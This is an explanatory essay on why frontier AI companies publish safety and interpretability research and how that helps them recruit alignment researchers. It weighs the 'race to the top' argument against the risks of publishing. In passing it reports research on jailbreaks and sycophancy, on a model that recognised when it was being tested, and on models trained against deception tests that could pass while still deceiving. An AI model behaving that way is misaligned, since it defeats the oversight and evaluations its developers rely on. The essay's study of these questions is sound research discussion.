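# Publishing safety and interpretability research to recruit alignment researchers

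## What safety teams at AI companies publish, and why hiring comes into it

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A large part of their work is capabilities research, which aims to make models more able, faster or cheaper, and they keep much of it secret. They also employ safety teams, which study how models go wrong and how to prevent it, and which regularly publish papers, posts and talks. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) described this split in *Career Update*, written when he was about to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic. As he understood it, people at Anthropic did not consider training the best models to be research and kept it private, but they treated safety as research and published it because they thought no company should compete on it.

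Hiring matters here because safety teams are short of people. Rohin Shah leads the Google DeepMind team that works on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work. In *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, Shah (2025) wrote that people were by far the team's biggest bottleneck. He guessed that increasing staff by a given percentage, up to 25%, would have about ten times the impact of increasing computing power by the same percentage. Some of the people such a team wants could also work at a university or a nonprofit, where researchers expect to publish, so a company that kept all its safety work secret would presumably have a harder time hiring them.

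### Three kinds of safety research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. DeepMind's alignment researchers gave a narrower working definition in a job advertisement, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, where they said they wanted to avoid cases where a system "knowingly acts against the wishes of its designers".

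*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) is a recent example from Google DeepMind. A sycophantic model drops a correct answer to agree with the user. A jailbroken model complies with a harmful request that it would normally refuse, because the request is disguised, for example as fiction. In both cases the model usually responds well to the plain prompt, so the researchers recorded that reply and trained the model to give it again when the prompt also contained the user's wrong opinion or the jailbreak text. They also tried training the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer. This method penalised the squared distance between the activations on the two prompts, over the text that both prompts share at the end. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, the two methods cut sycophancy about equally,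 and training on replies worked better against jailbreaks.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model. The field exists because nobody writes a language model's behavior by hand. Training produces billions of numbers whose purpose is not obvious from looking at them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computations the model performs.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) examines which of a model's internal states the model can put into words. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the internal state shifts the final layer's state at the same position in the text and all later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. Multiplying an internal state by the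 resulting matrix of derivatives (a Jacobian) gives a ranked list of the words that state disposes the model to say, now or later. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they suppressed such word-like states, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at complex reasoning.

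Model-behavior research covers how a model acts towards users, including its character, honesty and tendency to flatter. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) list one such project, in which DeepMind researchers trained frontier models on synthetic documents to instil positive traits. They also list a partner team's tests of whether language models manipulate people in harmful ways.

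These categories overlap. Sycophancy is a behavior towards users, so the consistency-training paper would also fit under model behavior. Safety research can overlap with capabilities research too. On two of the larger open models that Irpan and his co-authors tested, training on replies also raised scores on a standard test of general knowledge by about two standard errors.

### Where the work appears

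The most formal channel is the conference paper, which outside reviewers judge before it appears. Most AI researchers first post a preprint on arXiv, a public server that does no peer review, and may submit it to a conference later. Irpan and his co-authors posted their preprint in October 2025. Shah's list of posts includes an announcement of it, dated 4 November and written for readers of the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and argue.

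Some teams publish on their own sites. Anthropic's interpretability researchers use the Transformer Circuits Thread, which lets them put interactive figures in the text. Researchers also use forum posts to share results that don't suit a paper. For example, Smith and other members of DeepMind's interpretability team posted research snippets that they "didn't consider a good fit for turning into a paper".

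System cards, or model cards, are company documents that describe a model's abilities, risks and safety tests, and they are supposed to come out when the model is released. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after it made a preview version public. British lawmakers complained that the card lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations".

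| Channel | Named authors | Can others cite it? | Outside check before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference paper | Yes | Yes, and it counts most in academic hiring | Peer review |
| arXiv preprint | Yes | Yes | Only basic screening |
| Team's own site | Usually | Yes | Whatever the team arranges |
| Alignment Forum post | Yes, sometimes under a username | Yes, though it counts for less outside the field | None; readers comment afterwards |
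| System card or model card | Usually the company alone | Yes, as a company document | Varies |

System cards are less useful than other publications to researchers who want a record of their own, because a card may contain months of someone's work and still add nothing to that person's list of publications.

### How a result leaves the company

Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic appears to have published its full procedure, so the sequence below combines partial accounts from both. The steps may differ between companies and between papers.

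1. Internal draft (documented). In February 2025 Shah mentioned that his team already had a draft roadmap for AGI safety, which it used to plan research and hoped to publish within the year. A paper answering that description came out in early April. Drafts can also go to selected outsiders. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discussed the Gurnee paper with one of its authors in late May and early June 2026, about a month before release. As Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, recount, the paper was still changing at that point, partly in response to their questions.

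2. Publication review (documented, by people who went through it). This is the internal approval a paper needs before it may leave the company. Carlini wrote that approval at DeepMind had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had got his papers out only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". Shah's account is milder. He conceded that DeepMind's bureaucracy causes delays and sometimes tries to block things for silly reasons, but said that his team escalates the important cases and that this rarely happens to any one researcher. He was describing bureaucracy in general, and Carlini worked on security and privacy, so the two may not have met the same obstacles.

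3. Embargo (reported only). An embargo is a fixed delay before an approved paper may appear. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), that the company had tightened its rules. Slashdot's extract of the report mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

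4. Redaction (mostly inference). Neither company seems to have explained how it decides what to cut from a paper. Carlini argued that scientific papers should go out without "the puff of a PR release" or "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief", and he blamed DeepMind's leadership for not sharing that belief, which suggests that somebody was asking for changes of wording. There are clearer signs of selection. Shah and Farquhar say that the team published "some of our learnings" about probes, small detectors that read a model's activations to catch misuse, and that most of its work on mitigations is unpublished.

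5. Release (documented). The paper goes up, often with simpler material beside it. On 6 July 2026, the day the Gurnee paper appeared, the company also posted a plain-language version, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

Companies have little reason to hide the documented steps. Outsiders know least about embargoes and cuts, from which a prospective recruit would learn the most about how freely they could publish.

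### Two ways that publishing can recruit

Published work can attract applicants by showing what a team does and how well it does it. Existing papers are enough for this. Applicants may also be attracted by the prospect of publishing under their own names, but whether they can depends on the rules in place after they join.

Companies openly use their publications to recruit. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recounts the field's history, including much of his company's part in it, and ends his appeal to researchers by mentioning open jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team. The essay also asks for a "race to the top" in safety practice, so recruiting was not its only purpose. When applicants worried that bureaucracy stifled DeepMind's safety team, Shah offered them an overview of about a year and a half of the team's published work and invited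 them to compare it with other labs' output.

Written authorship promises are harder to find. The closest is probably in the advertisement for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research placement. Anthropic sets fellows the goal of a public output, such as a paper submission, and says that over 80% of earlier fellows produced papers, which gives applicants some reason to expect the same. But fellows mainly work with open-source models and public interfaces, so their papers are unlikely to reveal much about Anthropic's own systems, and the advertisement doesn't commit the company on what permanent staff may publish. Carlini did get assurances before he joined as an employee, but he got them in private, after more than twenty hours of conversations, and he admitted that they were special treatment which another recruit might not receive.

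A company's past papers can attract applicants even if new hires may not be able to publish similar work, as at DeepMind. In his February 2025 hiring post, Shah described the team's explanation of "grokking" (a model's sudden shift, long into training, from memorising examples to generalising) as the best anyone had produced. That paper came out in September 2023. Within two months of the hiring post, Carlini had resigned over paper approvals and the press had reported the embargo. Someone who admired the grokking paper and applied that spring was responding to work done under earlier rules. The paper was still impressive, but the applicant couldn't tell from it whether they would be able to publish one like it.

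The team still recruits this way. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) send applicants to the recap of published work for a sense of what the team does. They don't promise that recruits may publish, but they do offer external advising. Staff who value outside research may supervise people elsewhere on projects that don't need a frontier lab's resources, and the team counts over 70 such pieces of work in two years. Advisers may well end up as authors on some of them, but that is different from being allowed to publish their main work at DeepMind.

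DeepMind's safety team has kept publishing; its recap cites many papers from 2025 and 2026. A long list of recent papers is fair evidence that staff can often publish, but weaker evidence that they can publish any particular project, since applicants can't see the papers that reviewers stopped.

### Why a researcher may want citable work

Publishing papers helps companies hire researchers, most obviously because papers give researchers credit for their work. The Gurnee paper has sixteen authors, three of them marked as core contributors, as Liang (2026) noted in a slide summary for a Japanese research group. Readers can see from such marks who did most of the work, which they usually can't from a system card signed by the company.

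Outsiders also check published work, and several checked the Gurnee paper. Dehaene and Naccache objected in the first draft of their commentary that the paper had not shown all-or-nothing entry into the model's "workspace", a hallmark of conscious access in the human brain. The Anthropic team later found something similar. When the evidence was ambiguous, the model's later layers settled quickly on one reading. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer for a wider audience, also reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic invited the commentators, so this was a friendlier test than anonymous review, but Nanda's replication did not depend on Anthropic's models.

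Publishing also matters for a researcher's next job, because researchers can't show another employer work that sits in internal documents. When Carlini left DeepMind, he could have started a security nonprofit instead of joining Anthropic, and several potential funders were interested. He also briefly considered applying for a faculty post. A funder or university would almost certainly have looked at his papers. Papers may help newcomers in the same way. In his 2025 hiring post, Shah counted about 25 papers from the roughly 50 outside researchers his team had supervised over the previous year. Farquhar and Shah say many alumni of this outside advising now work full-time in safety, some at Google DeepMind and many at Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere.

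Finally, publishing lets other people use the work. When DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction in 2025, Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, named among his influences Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when it was being tested, and that subtracting a simple pattern of activations made it behave as though it weren't. Nanda's Alignment Forum page also lists the more recent WorkspaceBench, a set of 3,356 questions for judging how well a tool reads the contents of a model's workspace. Researchers who care mainly about whether AI turns out safe may value use by others more than credit, since a method that only one company knows about can protect only that company's models.

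Researchers differ in how they weigh publishing against practical influence. Carlini cared enough about publishing to leave a job over it, but his first reason for choosing Anthropic was that it trains large models and he could influence them before release. Farquhar and Shah expect their team to spend a growing share of its effort putting research into practice at Google, and a recruit who joins for that work may not mind publishing less.

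## The case that publishing attracts researchers and raises standards

Supporters of publishing claim that it attracts researchers to the publishing company and pushes other companies to do more safety work. Dario Amodei of Anthropic combines these claims in an argument he calls the "race to the top", in which one company sets an example that the others feel bound to match. He explained it at length on Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024 (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

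Amodei's main example was interpretability. One of Anthropic's earliest teams worked on it with Chris Olah, a co-founder of the company who had helped to start the field. The work had no commercial use for three or four years, and Anthropic was only running some early trials at the time of the interview. Amodei said the company shared its results publicly anyway because it thought the work would make models safer. He said interpretability "is often a draw" for people who come to Anthropic, and that he asks them to tell the employers they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Soon afterwards, he said, interpretability teams appear at other companies.

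Amodei had been blunter about recruiting a year earlier. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he said that companies could be drawn into competing over who did the best safety research, and could use it as a "recruiting point of competition". He said Anthropic used to do this "all the time with interpretability", until other organisations took it up whether or not they had cared about it before.

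Amodei also used this argument to defend Anthropic's decision to build frontier models. Patel asked how a safety-minded company could keep up with much richer rivals. Amodei admitted that there were serious trade-offs, but thought the race to the top made them more favorable than they looked. A company that fell behind the frontier would have less influence on its rivals. Someone who thinks that rivals don't copy good practice therefore has less reason to accept Anthropic's strategy as a whole.

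### The argument step by step

Laid out in order, the argument runs like this:

1. A company does good safety research and publishes it.
2. Researchers who care about safety see the work and join that company instead of a rival.
3. The rivals find out why they are losing people.
4. To stop losing them, the rivals set up similar teams.
5. The industry as a whole does more safety research.

Amodei also told Fridman that some rivals copy Anthropic because its research inspired them, and some because they worry about looking less responsible than everyone else. He described people inside other companies who see Anthropic publish something like its Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules on the safeguards that more capable models need) and push harder for an equivalent where they work. None of this requires anyone to change jobs, so publishing could raise standards even if it did nothing for recruitment.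 Amodei's conclusion is therefore better supported than his account of recruiting.

### Whether researchers come for the published work

Anthropic clearly did publish its interpretability research, but the only evidence in these interviews that this drew recruits is Amodei's own impression. He talks to the people who joined, and presumably hears much less from people who found interpretability dull and went elsewhere. His remark was also about interpretability itself rather than publishing. Someone might join to work on interpretability with Olah and not mind much whether the papers are public. But without the papers they probably wouldn't have known how good the team was, so publishing may be necessary for recruiting people even when it isn't what attracts them.

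Amodei's comparison with cybersecurity supports this. He told Patel that he had pushed for better security everywhere he had worked, but that it is "not something you can trumpet", since much of it has to happen quietly. Anthropic tried to put out one post about its security, but outsiders otherwise mostly see the results. He suggested that a good norm would be for safety researchers to avoid companies that suffer leaks. If he is right, good safety work has to be visible to win recruits.

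The comparison also points to a weakness in the race to the top. Competition for recruits rewards only the safety work that recruits can see. A competing company therefore has a reason to put its next hire into interpretability rather than security, even if security would reduce the risk more. Amodei treats this as an unfortunate difficulty with security, but it seems to me a general problem with the mechanism, since much safety work on deployed models is hard to show to outsiders for similar reasons.

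### Whether rivals notice and copy

Employers don't automatically learn why a candidate declined their offer, which is presumably why Amodei asks recruits to tell them. He didn't estimate how many do. At least one departing researcher, Carlini, did something similar when he left DeepMind for Anthropic. He criticised DeepMind's approval process for papers on his website, and he presented colleagues there with ways the leadership could better support security and privacy research. But the press reported tighter publication rules at DeepMind at around the same time, so telling an employer why you are leaving doesn't guarantee a change, or at least not a quick one.

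The timing of the interpretability teams fits Amodei's story fairly well. Anthropic began applying interpretability to language models in 2021. In the 2023 interview, Amodei said that others were "starting to do mechanistic interpretability now" and that he was very glad. He mentioned recent OpenAI work that used powerful models to interpret weaker ones. DeepMind's paper on grokking came out that September.

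Other explanations fit too. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recounts that Olah worked on mechanistic interpretability at Google and then at OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic. So two of the companies that supposedly copied Anthropic had employed the field's leading figure before Anthropic existed. They may have returned to the subject because the results were improving, or because language models had become central to their business and they wanted to know how the models worked. An account from a manager who set up a team at one of these companies after losing candidates to Anthropic would help, because Amodei was giving his own reading of his competitors' motives.

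Rival companies could also respond by setting up a small team for show, and Amodei is aware of this. When he explained to Fridman why he had left OpenAI, he said that he wanted safety to be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". He argues that researchers "are sophisticated and they look at substance", so a token team wouldn't win them back. That seems plausible for people already in the field, who can read the papers and talk to the authors, but less so for a student choosing a first job.

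Some of the copying, if it was copying, looks serious. In February 2025 Google DeepMind advertised for a new group to apply interpretability to models in production. The group started with only one lead and one hire, but the lead had already worked on safeguards that read the internal state of production models. That work meant solving some awkward engineering problems in the heavily optimised code that runs the models, and later projects could reuse the solutions.

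The same post also mentioned that DeepMind's interpretability team had cut back its research on sparse autoencoders after some disappointing results. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into concepts that people can recognise, and Amodei's essay two months later presented it as one of the main advances in the field. Anthropic had used it to find over 30 million such concepts in a single model. The field gained more from a team that tried these tools on its own problems and was prepared to drop them than it would have if Anthropic's example had merely produced a second team that admired them.

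### Drawing people across from other work

If every company sets up an interpretability team and they all hire from the same pool, researchers change employers and the total amount of safety work hardly changes. This could happen because the field is small. Amodei guessed in 2024 that about 100 people worked on mechanistic interpretability. For the industry to do more safety work, new people have to enter the field.

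Alignment researchers debated on an online forum in 2023 whether publishing interpretability work did more harm than good. One argument for publishing was that the people with the skills for technical alignment research are largely the same people who could do capabilities research. They include academics and master's and doctoral students, who are going to publish something anyway, and some of them will work on alignment instead if it is visible and respected. On this view, anyone who wants alignment research to grow by orders of magnitude can't rely on people who are already worried about AI, and has to win over existing university groups, including those in mathematics and physics.

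Supporters of this argument concede that academics who switch to safety because a topic is interesting or prestigious will drift towards research that is useful for capabilities as well as safety. They also concede that these academics will bring their own publishing habits into a community that has been unusually cautious about publishing. They claim only that this is better than what the same people would otherwise have done.

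I find the argument convincing for some recruits and weak for others. If publishing leads a doctoral student to work on interpretability instead of spending five years making image models more accurate, that is a clear gain. If the student had already decided to work on safety, publishing has changed at most where they do it. Hiring data can only partly settle how often each case occurs, because they don't show what people would have done otherwise. The argument also supports publishing by anyone, so universities and nonprofits could do some of this recruiting without the companies.

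Companies do have some advantages here, since they have money and the largest models and can hire people from outside AI. In its job advert *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, Anthropic asks for a strong record of research "in any field" together with some work on interpretability. Amodei told Fridman that Anthropic had hired a lot of physicists because theoretical physicists learn quickly, and in his essay he appeals particularly to neuroscientists. Anthropic warns in the advert that the first textbook is years away, so for now a physicist who wants such a job has to learn interpretability largely from published papers. Publishing therefore helps to train applicants as well as attract them, which is probably the best reason to think that it adds people to the field.

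### Why a company would go on publishing

If rivals copy whatever attracts recruits, the company that started it loses its advantage. Amodei accepts this, and told Fridman that once others have interpretability teams, Anthropic has "to invent some new thing."

Amodei gave a second example of the same pattern. In a December 2022 paper, Anthropic described a training method called constitutional AI. In this method, a model judges its own answers against a written list of principles, and training on those judgments improves the model. OpenAI later released a model spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. Amodei saw a strong resemblance, counted it as another success for the race to the top, and again concluded that Anthropic needed a new advantage. But he also noticed that the spec included some things missing from constitutional AI, and said Anthropic could adopt or learn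 from them. A company that publishes first can therefore learn from a rival's published improvements.

Whether this is a good enough reason depends on what the company wants. Anthropic says it wants the whole industry to behave better. A company with that aim wants its competitors to catch up, and Amodei said it doesn't matter who ends up winning as long as everyone copies good practices. Publishing would appeal less to a company that wanted only to hire well. It would pay for research that gave it a lead for a year or two, and then need something else that was new, impressive and safe to show to competitors.

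Publishing could also help another employer recruit. Anthropic's interpretability advert lists the company's own papers, then adds earlier work by members of the team, including *Multimodal Neurons*, which dates from Olah's time at OpenAI. OpenAI paid for that research, and a competitor now uses it to attract applicants. Researchers keep the credit for their papers when they change jobs, which gives a self-interested employer a reason to hesitate to publish.

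Amodei's commitment to openness also has limits. He told Patel that interpretability might in principle turn out to help with capabilities, and that Anthropic might then choose not to talk about it.

### What Amodei asked of other companies in 2025

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei acknowledged that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had some interpretability work under way and strongly encouraged them to put more resources into it. This suggests that by his standards the copying was far from complete.

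He tried to apply commercial pressure with this appeal and didn't mention competition for staff. He said Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain "a unique advantage", especially in industries that need explanations for decisions, such as mortgage lending, where the law requires them. He said competitors who didn't want Anthropic to have this advantage should invest more too. The invitation to apply to Anthropic comes separately.

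I think this is in tension with the case for publishing. In 2024 Amodei could point to years of published research with no commercial use, and Carlini understood that Anthropic published safety research because companies shouldn't compete on it. If Anthropic starts selling interpretability, it will have the same reason to keep its best methods private as it has with any other product. Competition for customers might well lead companies to do more interpretability research, as Amodei hopes, but publish less of it.

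In the essay, Amodei also proposes that governments require companies to disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He suggests this could encourage a race to the top, because companies could learn from each other and everyone could see who was behaving more responsibly. This is a much narrower requirement than publishing research, since a company can describe the tests it runs without explaining how to build them. But unlike voluntary publishing, a legal requirement would cover companies that don't care about impressing recruits.

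### How the companies word their job adverts

If published research attracts researchers, one would expect companies to mention it when they hire. They do, but unevenly.

OpenAI has advertised research jobs with very similar titles but different wording: *Researcher, Alignment Science*, *Researcher, Alignment* and *Researcher, Alignment Interpretability*. Anthropic has advertised for interpretability scientists, a manager for the same team, and someone to run safety experiments. Google DeepMind's most relevant advert is *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), from July. In June, DeepMind (2026) advertised a senior job in safety training for Gemini.

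| Company | Job | Wording about papers or publishing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Research scientist, interpretability | Names the team's "notable publications"; staff help to communicate results "internally and publicly" |
| Anthropic | Manager, interpretability | Names the team's "notable publications" |
| Anthropic | Safety experiments | Staff contribute to "research papers, blog posts, and talks" |
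| OpenAI | Researcher, alignment science | Staff produce "externally publishable research", on a condition |
| OpenAI | Researcher, alignment interpretability | First duty is to "develop and publish research" |
| OpenAI | Researcher, alignment | None |
| Google DeepMind | Research engineer, AGI safety and alignment | None |
| DeepMind | Senior staff scientist, Gemini safety | Applicants need at least one publication |

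The companies emphasize publishing most when they recruit for interpretability. OpenAI used the same phrase, "develop and publish research", in an earlier interpretability advert, so the wording seems settled. We would expect this emphasis if Amodei is right that interpretability is the subject on which companies have competed publicly for people. It may also just reflect that interpretability researchers are used to writing papers and would find a job without them odd.

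OpenAI's wording comes closer to promising authorship to permanent staff than the Anthropic Fellows advert does. Its alignment science researchers publish "when results advance the broader science of alignment", but OpenAI presumably decides which results qualify. The researchers must also build successful methods into the models that OpenAI deploys. The company cites its research on "confessions", in which a model learns to report the faults in an answer it has just given, as an example of the team's work.

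The OpenAI advert that doesn't mention publishing is harder to interpret. The work it describes overlaps a good deal with the alignment science team's, including how alignment changes with scale and whether models know when they are likely to be wrong. Perhaps a different manager wrote it. If OpenAI were offering the chance to publish as a substitute for money, jobs that include publishing might pay less. The alignment science job does, at $250,000 to $445,000 against $295,000 to $500,000 for the job whose advert omits publishing. But the interpretability job, where publishing is the first duty, has the same range as the job that doesn't mention it. Three adverts, possibly from different months, can't show much either way.

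DeepMind's formal advert is about research and adoption, and one of its four listed responsibilities is to make sure that product teams use the research correctly. The advert doesn't mention the team's papers, but the hiring post by Farquhar and Shah does. For its senior Gemini job, DeepMind lists a publication record as a minimum qualification, so it relies on research that applicants were able to publish earlier, quite possibly at other institutions.

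Papers matter less in some safety jobs at Google DeepMind. In its 2025 applied interpretability post, the company warned that parts of the work would touch on details of Gemini "that could not be published", and said that this wasn't a serious downside. It expected new hires to spend half their time on new research and half applying existing methods. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Rohin Shah for the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026, reports that Shah thinks the team's bottleneck has moved from working out the ideal approach to getting obviously useful things done inside a complicated organisation. That work requires more software engineers relative to machine-learning researchers. A good paper is a less obvious way to attract engineers who want to change how Gemini works, and their finished work may be as hard to show to outsiders as the security work that Amodei couldn't use for recruiting.

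## The case for keeping safety research closed

Some critics of publishing safety research suspect it could do more harm than most supporters assume, because research into how models work may help people build more powerful ones before anyone knows how to control them. Others worry that a rival company or a foreign spy could get a valuable method without doing the research. People often conflate these concerns because both are reasons for secrecy, but a company would have to hide different things from different people to address each one.

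Someone who worries that AI is dangerous cares how fast it improves, no matter who improves it. They would object if a company quietly used its own interpretability research to build a stronger model, but they might gladly share that research with a careful team at a rival. Someone who worries about competition would accept the first and object to the second.

### The argument from danger

The 2023 forum debate about publishing interpretability research grew out of a post by two alignment researchers, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, called *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They started with the usual reasons to publish, such as careers and outside feedback, and added that alignment probably needs many people working together. Hobbhahn and Chan thought publishing was good as long as it didn't advance capabilities more than alignment. The case that it might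 do so has five parts:

1. People who understand a system better find it easier to improve.
2. The more useful an interpretability result is for alignment, the more useful it probably is for capabilities.
3. Far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so most readers of a widely shared paper will care more about capabilities.
4. Nobody can take a result back once it is on the internet.
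5. A strong interpretability result, published openly, may therefore speed up capabilities more than alignment.

Interpretability could help capabilities researchers in several ways. A change that makes a network easier to understand might also make it more capable, though Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case where this had happened. A discovery might also give capabilities researchers an idea. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two recent papers that took a core motivation from Anthropic's work on induction heads, which are components that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. A later post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, discusses Hungry Hungry Hippos, a model design with this kind of origin. A good tool could also save time, since a developer who can see whether a model has learned a concept can adjust its training faster.

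Hobbhahn and Chan admitted that most progress in capabilities had come from broad ideas and trial and error, and hardly any from a detailed understanding of networks. They didn't find this very reassuring, because interpretability may have been too weak so far to help anyone. They also expected a few findings to matter far more than the rest, so publishing five minor results without harm is poor evidence that publishing a major one would be harmless.

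One reply to a related essay gave another reason to distrust the record. Trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, so capabilities researchers may start looking for ideas in fields they used to ignore, and interpretability is an obvious one.

Hobbhahn and Chan also described a danger that has little to do with capabilities. If researchers publish a test for deception, companies may train their models against it, and a model could then pass while still deceiving people in ways the test doesn't cover. They wanted researchers to keep some tests in reserve. They considered this danger much less important than the effect on capabilities, but secrecy is easier to justify here because a team loses little by publishing how a test works and keeping the particular questions private.

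### Do the two uses rise together?

The case for keeping safety research closed depends heavily on the claim that the more useful research is for alignment, the more useful it is for capabilities. Among the researchers Hobbhahn and Chan asked for their views, Lucius, who gave only a first name, defended this claim most firmly. Lucius thought interpretability had done little for capabilities because it was still very bad. Real alignment, in Lucius's view, would probably require enough understanding to write a language model by hand, in ordinary code and without training, that performed about as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Developers had found current designs largely by poorly informed guesswork, so Lucius expected that anyone with that much understanding could improve on them enormously.

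A commenter compared safety research to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into a part for reactors and a part for bombs. Some insights may help alignment slightly more than capabilities, but the commenter doubted that anyone could pick them out in advance. If the commenter is right, this also undermines the graded release that Hobbhahn and Chan recommended, because authors would have to judge a result's risk before deciding who may see it.

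Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, disagreed about the methods people were using. Several techniques that make a network easier to interpret also make it worse at its task, and he thought it might be especially important to publish those. His objection is fair for methods that change the model, but Lucius was talking about understanding, which could help someone build a better model even if the tool used to gain it had made the original model worse.

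Some researchers hope that Lucius's claim is true. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford researcher argues that close study of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words, has already led to many fundamental improvements. The researcher wants the field to look for methods with "a clear path from analysis to improvement". Much of the work on attention was informal analysis, so whether it supports the claim depends partly on how broadly one defines interpretability. But interpretability research is more likely to improve models if the field sets out to do so.

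Even if a result's usefulness for both alignment and capabilities rises with its strength, it doesn't follow that researchers should publish weak results and hide strong ones. Suppose that publishing a result of strength *u* adds *au* to alignment and *cu* to capabilities, measured so that a unit of one cancels a unit of the other. The net value is (*a* − *c*)*u*, so if *a* is larger, every result is worth publishing, and if *c* is larger, none is. A result's strength affects only the size of the net benefit or harm.

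The answer changes if publishing also has a benefit *r*, such as bringing people into the field, that doesn't depend on the strength of the result, *u*. The net value of publishing is then *r* + (*a* − *c*)*u*. If *c* is larger than *a*, publishing is worthwhile while *u* is below *r*/(*c* − *a*) and harmful above that point. Someone can therefore consistently want open research now and closed research later, but only if they think that recruitment is very valuable and that strong results favor capabilities. Impressive papers probably attract more people, so *r* would grow with *u*, and the right time to stop publishing would come later or never.

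### What the numbers of researchers imply

A commenter on the post drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, arguing that publishing must be very good for relative progress because so few people worked on interpretability and so many on capabilities.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 people study interpretability and 10,000 work on capabilities. A new paper saves a week for every interpretability researcher and for one in every hundred capabilities researchers. Both fields gain 100 weeks of work, but interpretability moves forward by a week and capabilities by about a hundredth of a week. If the aim is for safety to catch up, the paper has helped a lot.

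The paper would do much more for capabilities if it contained something that every developer adopted. Hobbhahn and Chan's example was superposition, the way a network packs more concepts into its internal state than it has separate places to put them. They thought a breakthrough here could greatly improve our ability to understand language models, but could also lead to designs that need perhaps a tenth of the computing power. All 10,000 capabilities researchers would then benefit. By these numbers, most papers are worth publishing but a few are not, and the commenter disagrees with Hobbhahn and Chan mainly about how likely a paper is to be one of those few.

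Hobbhahn and Chan saw a possible benefit in this sort of breakthrough. If models became cheaper because people understood them better, they might also be easier to understand, which could be better than progress by trial and error. But they expected that developers would soon start modifying the new designs by trial and error and lose much of this benefit.

### Whether researchers can avoid dangerous work

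In his contribution to the post, Neel Nanda accepted much of the danger argument. He expected good interpretability to help both alignment and capabilities, and he was concerned about papers that directly give capabilities researchers an idea. But he thought researchers should mostly deal with this when they choose a project, because research that would do direct harm if published is usually not worth doing when the same person could work on something more clearly useful for alignment. He wanted a large field that included academics, some of whom would be excited about capabilities, so he thought "do no harm" was too high a standard.

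Nanda thought that worrying about indirect effects, such as helping the field grow or discovering something fundamental that someone else builds on, was too difficult and paralysing to be worthwhile. He was especially concerned about newcomers, whom he often saw working without a mentor and very stressed about the harm they might cause. A first project like that probably won't produce good research, let alone accidentally advance capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan gave beginners much the same advice, and told anyone seriously worried about a result to ask somebody more senior.

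Casper also thought it was often better to avoid work that was too risky to publish, and he wanted people who do such work to have no stake in the profits that might come from it. Lucius could hardly accept the advice to avoid such work, though, because in his view the understanding that alignment needs is the risky part. Nanda's advice is sound if there are plenty of useful projects that help alignment much more than capabilities. If there are few, a researcher who follows it will avoid the most important work.

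Another contributor, listed only as Richard, wanted to publish almost all interpretability research. He ranked its dangers far below other problems, including the relationship between the effective altruism movement and AI companies. He suspected that people who objected to publishing were mostly following a rule against contributing to capabilities, and hadn't estimated how much difference a paper would make. Nanda thought interpretability had so far had almost no effect on either alignment or capabilities, so the evidence in 2023 was broadly consistent with Richard's view, though it couldn't show what would happen if the field succeeded.

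The forum user 1a3orn argued that secrecy would slow safety research more than its supporters realised. Much of interpretability consists of tools, which people improve by using them, but supporters of secrecy pictured it as a theory that needed one big insight. Thousands of people have complained about the standard software for building neural networks, fixed small faults and added options, and it is far better as a result. 1a3orn expected open interpretability tools to speed up capabilities too, but preferred a world in which capabilities were six months ahead and everyone could look inside their models.

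The field seems to have worked this way since. For example, DeepMind tried sparse autoencoders and got disappointing results, and a method that never leaves the team that invented it doesn't get that kind of test. Secrecy would do less harm if one discovery really did account for most of the progress, but publishing would also be most dangerous in that case.

### Closed communities and invited workshops

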